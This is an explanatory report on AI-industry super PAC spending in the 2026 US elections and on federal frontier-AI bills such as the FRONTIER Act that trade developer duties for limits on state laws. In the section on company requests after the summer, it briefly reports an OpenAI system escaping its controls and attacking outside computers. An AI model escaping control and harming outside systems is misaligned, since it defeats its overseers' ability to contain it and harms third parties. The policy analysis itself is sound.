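Public First's committees backed at least three Texans, including the Republican Alex Mealer, who received about $234,000 in support. Mealer wants "clear, uniform regulations" across the country and hopes to write Trump's AI framework into law. That framework would override state AI laws that Public First Action wants to protect. The committee may have cared more about her support for safeguards than her position on state laws, or wanted an ally in a winnable seat.

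In North Carolina, Leading the Future spent at least $100,000 on advertising for Laurie Buckhout, who won a crowded Republican primary. In Illinois, it spent more than $1 million on Melissa Bean, a former congresswoman who beat several Democrats to her left, according to Fox News. It also backed Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman who had gone to prison for misusing campaign money, but he lost.

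The network's advertising can look more effective than it was. In Montana, American Mission spent $877,000 supporting Aaron Flint, who won a Republican primary by 30 points. His opponent, Al Olszewski, told Wieder that no grassroots candidate could compete with that much money. But Flint also had Trump's endorsement, which is one of the biggest advantages a candidate can have in a Republican primary.

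### Why the advertisements rarely mentioned AI

American Mission promoted Gober to Texans as a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The closest it came to mentioning AI was a line about investing in technology to "defeat China". Its advertisement for Steinmann promised that she would advance "American innovation", support the police and lower the cost of living. Public First's committees also campaigned mostly on other subjects. In Utah they spent more than $950,000 on the Republican congresswoman Celeste Maloy, and one advertisement for her quoted Trump as saying that she "will never let you down". In Oregon, an AI-funded committee praised the Democrat Val Hoyle for standing up to drug companies.

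Talking about AI would have been risky for Leading the Future. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters said the technology's risks outweighed its benefits, and many people do not want data centres near their homes. A candidate advertised as the AI industry's choice might have lost votes.

Public First's position was more popular, but few people vote on it. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue. An ad about Trump or drug prices was likely to persuade more people than one about safety testing. Manhattan was an exception because Bores had made AI central to his campaign, but even there Think Big soon switched to ads about ICE.

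The committees can do this because they need members of Congress, not voters, to agree with them about AI, and a member knows who paid for the advertisements even if the voters don't. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told The Texas Tribune that candidates usually take note of who spends on their behalf. The drawback is that victories won this way are weak evidence of what the public wants. Republicans who chose Gober because he sounded like a Trump loyalist did not vote for a federal override of state AI laws.

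### The July tally

By CNBC's count on 9 July, Leading the Future had backed 28 congressional candidates. Twenty-five had won their primaries, two had not yet faced voters, and only Jackson had lost. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and its candidates had won all of them except Bores's.

These records are much less impressive than they look. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that the AI committees mostly support sitting members of Congress, who nearly always win. Many of the other candidates they backed were already ahead or had Trump's endorsement. A group that backs favourites will have a high success rate whether or not its advertisements work, and the favourite also won the race on which both networks spent the most that year.

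The winners may still be useful to the network. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, described the strategy as electing "kindred spirits", people who already agree with the industry and will vote accordingly. He doubted, though, that first-term members would have much say over which bills move. Vandewalker thought the money would probably also influence members whose races the network had not spent on, as Fairshake's may have done with the stablecoin law.

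## March to November 2026: federal bills that trade duties on developers for limits on states

In February 2026 Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the 2025 moratorium in the House, told a conference that it had only been a "messaging amendment". He said he had not expected it to leave committee and was not surprised that the Senate removed it, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte*. He now wanted Congress to define which AI rules belonged to the federal government and which to the states, in a bill that could get 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats. Five months later he and a Democrat introduced a bill that paired federal duties on frontier developers with limits on state law.

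### The White House framework of March 2026

On 20 March, the White House published the legislative framework promised in Trump's December order. The administration asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and set one national standard. States would keep their general laws, their zoning powers over data centres and the rules for their own use of AI. The administration's other proposals included protections for children, measures against scams and energy costs, and a way for people to stop unauthorised AI copies of their voice or likeness (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

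None of these was a safety duty on frontier developers. The administration opposed creating a federal body to write AI rules and preferred existing regulators and industry-led standards. Developers would probably have escaped SB 53 without taking on equivalent federal duties, as they would have under the moratorium.

Republicans hoped that children's safety would bring in the Democratic votes they lacked. House leaders and the administration wanted to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Marsha Blackburn, who had abandoned the 2025 deal, drafted the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which combined preemption with protections for children, artists and conservative speech. Her draft did more about frontier models than the White House's, because it would have required evaluations once a system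 reached certain capabilities. She had not formally introduced it when the law firm Manatt reviewed it in *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, and Manatt judged it unlikely to advance as written.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, with two more members from each party. Days earlier Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the duties in the draft were mandatory.

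The duties would apply to companies that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as in the state laws. Such a company would have to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks. It would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Private auditors would check the company every six months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, would certify the auditors.

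In return, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, and Congress could then renew the ban. States could still regulate how people and companies used a model after its release. Tech Times describes the ban as a bar on new state laws, but also reports that Trahan's office said the draft would override California's existing AB 2013, on training data, and parts of its SB 942, on watermarks for AI content. The office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) likewise concluded that the draft could override all three.

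### Objections to the draft

On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze, including Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose own frontier bill the White House had helped to stop. They warned that the industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast. The line between developing a model and using it is easy to dispute in court. If a state forbade chatbots to encourage self-harm, for example, a company could argue that it can obey only by training its model differently, and that the law therefore regulates development.

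Unions objected to any limit on the states. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, said she would applaud a serious effort to regulate dangerous AI but not one that tied states' hands, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued that state legislators had protected the public from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. His argument is strongest against a long freeze, because the technology changes in months. The ban would expire after three years, which partly addresses his concern, but Congress could extend it, and companies would have those three years to organise for an extension.

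The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft on the day it came out, saying it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One of them, Ted Lieu of California, had led the House's bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte. According to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the draft's supporters included two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that some industry groups objected too, but describes the draft as the best chance yet for significant federal action.

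The sponsors then split up the draft, which might have had to pass through eight House committees as a single bill. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), eleven bills containing most of the draft, on subjects such as research and workforce training, cleared the House Science Committee in July. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July.

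### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. It divides developers into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it. The revenue and spending tests cover the previous three years combined and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
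|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a risk plan; yearly audit; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a federally licensed verifier |

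The spending test closes the gap that the amended RAISE Act left for start-ups with large budgets and little revenue. A start-up that spent $1 billion of its investors' money on AI would count as large once it earned about $17 million a year.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds, which would narrow the law's coverage, but could not lower them. If better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing, the Under Secretary could not extend the law to those models. Newsom had made a similar complaint about SB 1047's thresholds.

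### Risk plans, audits and incident reports

A large developer's risk plan would have to explain how the company sets risk thresholds, tests models against them, protects model weights and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. Under the three state laws, a company can cover these topics with modest promises. The FRONTIER Act would instead give the Under Secretary 180 days to write federal minimum requirements for the plans.

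The bill would require every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year to determine whether it had followed its own plan, as Illinois will from 2028. Very large developers would also need a licensed outside verifier to judge whether the plan and the company's precautions were adequate, which the Illinois law does not require.

The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so it could accept a serious risk if it expected large enough benefits. It would report to the company and the Under Secretary at least every six months and recommend corrections. The company would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that response was adequate.

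The bill would fine a company for refusing access or failing to reply to the verifier. It has no explicit penalty for rejecting the verifier's recommendations, although it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The verifier's main recourse is to refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

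The company would choose and pay its verifier, as it does a financial auditor. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, but the bill would protect it from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. People who were harmed could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Few organisations might accept the work without that protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them.

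The bill's incident reporting rules are stricter than those in the state laws. Developers would have to tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours if someone stole a model's weights or if they lost control of a model, even if nobody had been hurt. The amended RAISE Act requires a report of theft only after it has caused death or injury.

Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation, so a large developer that published its plan a month late could owe about $30 million. California's law sets the same $1 million maximum but does not multiply it by the day. State attorneys general could also sue under the federal law, though the US Attorney General could put their suits on hold by filing his own.

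### The power to halt a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. An order would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

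The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. If he served one on 1 March, the company would have until 11 March to request a hearing, and if it asked on the last day, he would have to decide by 10 April. The order would expire on 15 April unless he replaced it with a final order, which would require a written finding. Final orders would last 90 days, and he could renew them only on a new finding. While a provisional order was in force, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds, so a company might have to withdraw its main product for 45 days before a judge considered whether the evidence justified the order.

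Under the federal bill, a company that disobeyed could pay $10 million a day, and a person could go to prison for up to ten years, but only for wilfully violating an order. In 2024 Y Combinator had wrongly claimed that SB 1047 would jail founders who failed to foresee misuse.

The bill would also give companies some protection from the government by making this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Even the president would have to go through the Secretary of Commerce and, in the end, a court.

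### What states would lose under Section 9(b)

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that places "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside audits, incident reports, or transparency about catastrophic risks. This is narrower than the June draft, which would have barred states from regulating AI development in general, but it has no expiry date.

Other clauses preserve general laws that do not single out AI developers, rules for businesses that use AI, laws protecting minors, and states' rules for their own purchases. In Utah, Fiefia's HB 286 would probably keep its provisions on child protection plans but lose those on risk plans and incident reports.

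Some state laws stricter than anything now in force may fall outside the three subjects. On 18 November Newsom released proposals from a group of experts for the next California rules, which Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) summarises. The state would require independent testing throughout a model's development and more incident reporting, both of which Section 9(b) would likely block. The proposals would also let California order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its own successors. These powers might survive because they are not disclosures, audits or incident reports, and so might a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases like SB 1047's. Developers would surely argue that such laws conflicted with the Secretary's power to halt models, and a court might agree.

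In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, ARI welcomed some of the changes since June but still opposed the preemption clause. It also objected that the bill left out a protected way for employees to report violations of the new federal rules. The whistleblower provisions in California and Illinois would probably survive, because they are not among the three subjects either.

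### What would happen to the Illinois audit

Illinois' SB 315 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to get a yearly independent audit from 2028. Audits are one of the three subjects, so the outcome depends on the meaning of "new", which the federal bill does not define.

If "new" means adopted after the federal act, the Illinois audit requirement stands, because Pritzker signed the law in July 2026. If it means additional to the federal duties, Illinois could require only what the federal audit already covers. The sponsors appear to have intended neither reading. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the clause "is aimed at" state frontier laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which suggests that it would override all three. But a court would start from the statute's text and might give the summary little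 weight.

On the sponsors' reading, a company the size of OpenAI would no longer face the Illinois audit but would fall under a stricter federal regime, with a yearly audit and an assessment every six months. Illinois would require a hypothetical developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $700 million of AI spending over three years to hire an auditor. The federal bill would not require an audit of that developer, because it had spent less than $1 billion and would therefore be a frontier developer but not a large one.

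The bill sets no later start date for Section 9, so states would apparently lose their powers as soon as the president signed it. Large developers, however, would have a year to publish their first federal plan and complete their first audit. California's requirement to publish and follow a plan, in force since January 2026, could lapse months before the federal one began.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force and weaker ones would be preempted, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Illinois audit would then probably survive for the hypothetical developer, since an audit protects the public more than no audit. The change would matter little for the very large companies, because the federal checks would be stricter. Illinois could also later go further by, for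 example, requiring auditors of smaller frontier companies to judge whether their plans were adequate, which Section 9(b) as introduced would forbid.

A federal floor would still need a way to compare state laws with the federal one. A state might require faster incident reports but weaker audits than Congress does. It might lose its faster deadline if courts compared the laws as a whole, but it would keep the deadline if they compared them clause by clause. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it was unclear which method she intended or who would decide.

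### The rewritten bill and its rivals

The revised version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build more advanced AI. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. In September he hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote in December on a package including it. Politico reported in November that Trahan might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan's party takes over the House in January, so she will depend less on a Republican partner there.

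| Proposal | Duties on frontier developers | Effect on state laws | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (Blackburn) | Evaluations triggered by a model's capabilities | Broad preemption | Published as a draft; Manatt thought it unlikely to advance |
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Risk plans, incident reports, audits every six months | No state rules on AI development for three years | Split into smaller bills |
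| FRONTIER Act (same sponsors) | Risk plans, incident reports, audits, emergency orders | No "new" duties in three subjects, without an expiry date | Introduced in July; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Trahan's revision | The same, plus more incident reporting and rules on AI that builds AI | Overrides only weaker laws | Outline published |
| Ban on superintelligence (Casar and Sanders) | Permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control | Unclear | Proposed |

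Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced the only one of these proposals that would permanently stop companies from building certain systems. It makes the FRONTIER Act look moderate, which may help Trahan win over colleagues who want some regulation but not a ban.

### What companies asked for after the summer

In the week Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, news broke that an OpenAI system had escaped its controls and attacked outside computers. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) used the incident to argue for the bill and called it the strongest federal proposal so far. The June draft already contained audits and incident reports, so the sponsors did not add those duties in response to the escape. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the escape within 72 hours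 as a loss of control. The Secretary could have halted the system only if he found an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage, which would have been much harder to show.

Other incidents followed, and on 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. This went further than its 2024 letter to Wiener, which said Congress should handle frontier safety but named no binding rule for it to pass.

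On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. No statute backs these promises and nobody can enforce them in court. The accord may even reduce the pressure for a binding frontier rule, because opponents of legislation can now point to audits that the companies have accepted voluntarily. Anthropic, at least, evidently did not regard the accord as a substitute for legislation, since its chief executive was still asking for a law two months later.

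On 30 November Dario Amodei published an outline for frontier legislation that went well beyond the FRONTIER Act. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he proposed:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally,
- independent testing, with a government power to block unsafe models,
- outside evaluators inside the companies, with access like an employee's,
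- safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further,
- possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successor.

Amodei still rejected a full pause, and Casar answered that slowing down was not enough. Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks for safety reasons. Its competitors might not do the same without a law, so a mandatory wait would also spare Anthropic the disadvantage of slowing down alone.

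Leading the Future changed its position less. After the Manhattan primary, it endorsed a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails", which could describe the FRONTIER Act or something much weaker. Its nonprofit fears that the Illinois audits could become politicised. That concern applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act, under which a federal official would license the verifiers, giving a presidential administration more control over the checks than Illinois gives its governor.

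### Does support for federal rules depend on preemption?

Part of the industry seems willing to accept this trade. The Business Software Alliance opposed SB 53, which doesn't require outside audits, but supported the June draft, which required one every six months and mainly offered a limit on state laws in exchange. The Alliance may also have supported the draft because few of its members train frontier models, so the audits would cost them little. Even so, its support shows that some trade groups will accept strict rules for a handful of large companies if Congress stops the states from writing others. The Computer & Communications Industry Association has spent two years arguing for preemption, but it was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the FRONTIER Act (according to Broadband Breakfast), perhaps because the preemption had become too narrow for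 it.

Some of the bill's Democratic supporters also favor a single national rule. Scott Peters of California, who had signed the 2024 letter urging Newsom to veto SB 1047, praised the FRONTIER Act for setting uniform standards instead of a fifty-state patchwork, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor from Indiana, had made the same argument for the June draft and added that a patchwork would help China. Obernolte's reluctance to join the revision is consistent with this preference for uniform rules, though he may not have refused.

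Anthropic's support for duties on developers does not seem to depend on limits on states. It backed SB 53 and SB 315 while the states were free to go further, and the advocacy group it funds accepts preemption only in return for stronger federal safeguards. OpenAI's position is less clear. It supported the Illinois law without getting preemption, but it has long argued against state laws on the grounds that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models.

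A federal floor gives a large developer much less than a ceiling does. The company already has to meet California's requirements, and those of New York and Illinois start to apply in January 2027. A ceiling, if Congress drafted it broadly enough, would protect the company from whatever those states do next, including Newsom's proposals for shutdown orders and limits on AI that builds AI. A floor would leave those risks in place and add federal duties. The company would benefit mainly because competitors everywhere would have to meet the same minimum, and because states might see less need to legislate if that minimum were high.

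Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already agreed on disclosure, transparency and outside audits. If he is right, the dispute is mainly about what states may require beyond those. Once Trahan publishes her text, it will test how many of the companies that asked for mandatory federal rules in the autumn still want them without a limit on stricter state laws.

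## November 2026: the election results and what the spending achieved

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress, which will decide what happens to Trahan's bill. The two AI networks had spent heavily in the primaries, but by the autumn they were avoiding most of the races that decided control of Congress.

### The retreat before the vote

Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million directly on candidates in the primaries, by Sledge's count from federal filings. By late October they had spent another $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Only 5% of this direct spending, about $3 million, went to contested general-election races. The networks spent about seven times as much for and against Alex Bores.

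HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter that examines Sledge's figures in detail, attributes $7.4 million of the general-election spending to Leading the Future. Less than a third of that $7.4 million went to competitive races, although the network still had $34 million in cash. Public First spent nothing on the general election until late October and had spent $1.1 million by October 26.

Two of Leading the Future's donors had also pulled back. Greg Brockman and his wife had paid half of a $50 million commitment. In September they withheld the rest, according to a New York Times report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. NDTV Profit links the decision to strong pressure from OpenAI employees after the Bores race. In mid-October Ron Conway, the network's only publicly named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again, and started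 a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and the Democrats. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported in July that seven of the company's employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, the small super PAC that wants strict safety rules. One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of that. He gave another $200,000 to Dream NYC, which supported Bores, and $28,000 to the campaigns of Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel. He told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

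Sledge's sources attribute the retreat to public opinion. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen said the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centre construction. Leading the Future's own explanation is that money has more effect in primaries, where it can make a candidate known and shape the candidate's approach to AI policy, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which cites TechCrunch.

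Both are probably true. The research described below supports the preference for primaries. But the network ended the campaign with just over $20 million left, so neither the lost donations nor a shortage of funds kept it out of the close races. It may be saving the money for 2028, when it says it will spend again. It may also have found that candidates in close races did not want its help, since by October some were competing to seem more willing to regulate AI.

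### The final totals

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own figures |
| Direct spending on congressional primaries | $27.4 million | About $23 million |
| Direct spending on the general election by 26 October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

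The totals and win counts come from NDTV Profit, which published them about two days after the vote. One of the two uncalled races was the Mississippi Senate contest, where Leading the Future backed the Republican incumbent, Cindy Hyde-Smith. The other may have been Aaron Flint's House race in Montana, which he later lost. Leading the Future's final win count is therefore between 41 and 43, and more likely 41 or 42.

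The totals are much larger than the direct spending, especially for Public First, which had spent about $24 million directly on federal candidates by late October. The rest of its total presumably includes its nonprofit's advertising and lobbying, spending in the campaign's last week, and gifts to other committees, such as $3 million to one that supported Wiener. Much of it cannot be checked against public filings.

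The Leading the Future network had announced $140 million in commitments, but it spent $54 million and had about $20 million left, for a total of about $75 million. Its super PACs had reported receiving almost exactly that amount by the middle of the year, which suggests that much of the $140 million never arrived.

Neither network was among the election's largest spenders. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million and the crypto industry's Fairshake $166 million.

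### Why the win rates mean little

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won about 85% of their races, compared with 59% for Public First. As in the primaries, Leading the Future mostly backed favourites, so its higher win rate does not mean it spent its money better.

Suppose a super PAC backs 48 candidates. Forty-two are in safe seats, where each has a 95% chance of winning, and six are in toss-ups. If the money has no effect, the group should expect about 40 wins in the safe seats and three in the toss-ups, a success rate of 89%. If its advertising is very effective and raises each toss-up candidate's chance from 50% to 60%, the expected number of wins rises by only 0.6. Luck alone would typically move the total by about two in either direction, so nobody could detect the effect from the number of wins.

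The count also doesn't show where the money went. If the group spent $100,000 on each safe seat and $1 million on each of the six toss-ups, most of its money would be in the toss-ups. It could lose half of them and still accurately report an 89% success rate.

A Fairshake spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money backed losing candidates.

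White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, calculated that safe seats made up 61% of the contests for crypto and AI committees together and received 18% of the money. By the morning after the vote, the industries' side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called, after spending $74.7 million on those nine. About $64 million of that was crypto money that failed to stop Sherrod Brown in Ohio, although the losses are often described as a defeat for AI money.

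The AI networks' own losses were smaller, and several had little to do with their positions on regulation. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, which found that most Republicans lost regardless of which network supported them. Public First spent $960,000 in the primary on Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican, who then lost in a district his party had redrawn to win. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group outside both networks, supported Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas, and all four lost, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

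### South Carolina

Leading the Future made its largest general-election effort for Darline Graham, who had taken over her late brother Lindsey Graham's Senate seat in July with Trump's backing. She looked safe at first because Trump had carried South Carolina by 18 points in 2024. In September the network announced $2 million for Republican Senate candidates in four states, including South Carolina. As the polls tightened, Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to the network, began supporting her too.

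The two groups together spent $4.8 million on Graham, according to UA.News. Other counts range from $4.1 million to $4.5 million, probably because they stop at earlier dates. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, the first Democrat to win a Senate seat there in more than two decades.

Opponents used the money against Graham, the candidate it was meant to help. She said in an August debate, "We need to build data centers." Andrews called her "Data Center Darline", and a Democratic group ran an advertisement claiming that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign", as quoted in Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* (2026). Laurie Buckhout, the North Carolina Republican whom Leading the Future had spent money to support in her primary, also faced an advertisement about her super PAC support, and she lost.

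Graham might well have lost even without the industry's money, since Democrats also won the Senate race in Texas, where AI money was not a factor. The attacks probably hurt her, but it is unclear from the result how much. Pro-regulation groups called the outcome a backfire, and Brad Carson of Public First said her defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you".

### Wiener, Rutinel and Donalds

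Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco, and Rutinel unseated the Republican Gabe Evans in Colorado's 8th District. Rutinel had made his work on AI law central to his campaign. Public First spent $600,000 against Evans, and Chris Larsen's committee had spent $977,000 on Rutinel in the primary.

Rutinel's victory is more informative because he beat an incumbent in a competitive seat, though the national swing to Democrats helped him. Both results show that a legislator who wrote a state AI law could still reach Congress when the industry's main network stayed out of the race. Congress will now have two members who have negotiated such laws with the companies and know where the drafting went wrong.

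In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship. He then came out in favour of state AI regulation that the network's funders oppose. Public First had also advertised for him, and it seems to have judged him better. Leading the Future's mistake matters because a governor can sign or veto the kind of law it wants to prevent. Donalds would probably have won without its advertisements, so he owed it little.

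Other winners' positions are hard to classify. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's largest beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after the election and said AI could cure cancer or "destroy our kids". Jimmy Panetta of California, who had nearly $600,000 in support, was closer to the network's line and stressed American competitiveness. On the other side, Public First had spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee of North Carolina survive a primary. She co-chairs the House Democratic commission on AI, whose leaders rejected the Obernolte and Trahan draft in June.

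### How many votes outside money moves

Political scientists usually find that campaign persuasion has little effect in general elections. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments, in which campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters and left others alone, and added nine of their own. The average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Most people already know which party they will vote for, and a leaflet or visit in October does not change that.

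Most of those experiments concerned personal contact and mail, while super PACs mainly buy advertising. In *Political Advertising and Election Results* (2018), Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, where viewers see different numbers of advertisements. In the presidential elections from 2004 to 2012, a large advertising advantage (one standard deviation) widened a candidate's margin by about half a percentage point. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw used similar comparisons for elections from 2000 to 2018 in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022). They found much larger effects further down the ballot, as one would expect where voters know less about the candidates.

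Primaries offer more room for persuasion because the candidates share a party label. Kalla and Broockman noted that the experiments on primaries and ballot measures did find effects. This is the best argument for Leading the Future's strategy, but the effects may not last. In 2006 Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas let Alan Gerber and three colleagues randomize where and when about $2 million of its early advertisements ran. The heaviest advertising raised Perry's support by roughly five points, but most of the gain vanished within a week or two, according to *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011). If that holds in general, the advertisements against Bores in December and January did little to change the vote in June, except by drawing attention and money to the race.

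In 2010 the Supreme Court allowed companies and unions to spend independently on elections, which some states had banned until then. *The Business of American Democracy*, by Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams (2016), compares those states with the rest to study the effect of outside spending as a whole. It estimates that the ruling raised Republicans' chances of winning a state house seat by about four percentage points, assuming that their chances would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups of states. If that is roughly right, Meta's money for legislative candidates could matter more per dollar than any of the networks' spending in Senate races.

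### Deterrence and access

A super PAC can also influence politicians without changing any election. In its launch announcement, quoted in the opinion magazine The Argument, Leading the Future threatened to oppose candidates who did not share its agenda. A legislator who believes the threat may drop a bill before the group has spent anything.

In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan present a formal model in which an interest group wins a candidate's support partly by giving and partly by threatening to give to the other side. They predicted that narrow interest groups would mostly fund candidates who were winning easily, and found this pattern in House elections from 1984 to 1990. Leading the Future's choice of safe seats fits the prediction, but the group may simply want grateful friends in office. Chamon and Kaplan's data also cover only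 direct contributions, which are much smaller than what a super PAC can spend.

The networks' record on deterrence in 2026 is mixed. Leading the Future attacked one sponsor of an AI law, and he lost. It did not carry out its threat against any other sponsor, and Wiener and Rutinel will sit in the House. Guardrails Alliance, on the opposite side, used the same method. It spent more than $1 million each against Flint and Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles congressman, and $612,000 against Buckhout. All three lost. Flint and Buckhout, both Republicans, may have lost only because of the swing toward Democrats, but Gomez is a Democrat who lost to another Democrat, Angela Gonzalez-Torres, whom Guardrails also supported.

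A member of Congress now has to weigh the industry's money against the risk of being attacked for taking it. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members would be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters on this issue". He wants that to be true, but campaigns did act as if it were. The Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account. It found two advertisements from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned Big Tech. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns for such messages, and its count covers advertisements complaining about electricity prices and billionaires as well as AI safety.

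There is better evidence that donations help donors get access to officials. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a liberal advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all campaign donors. The group told a randomly chosen share of the offices that the visitors had donated, and those offices made a senior official available three to four times as often as the others. The visitors were ordinary donors, and people who have spent half a million dollars on a race probably get at least as much access.

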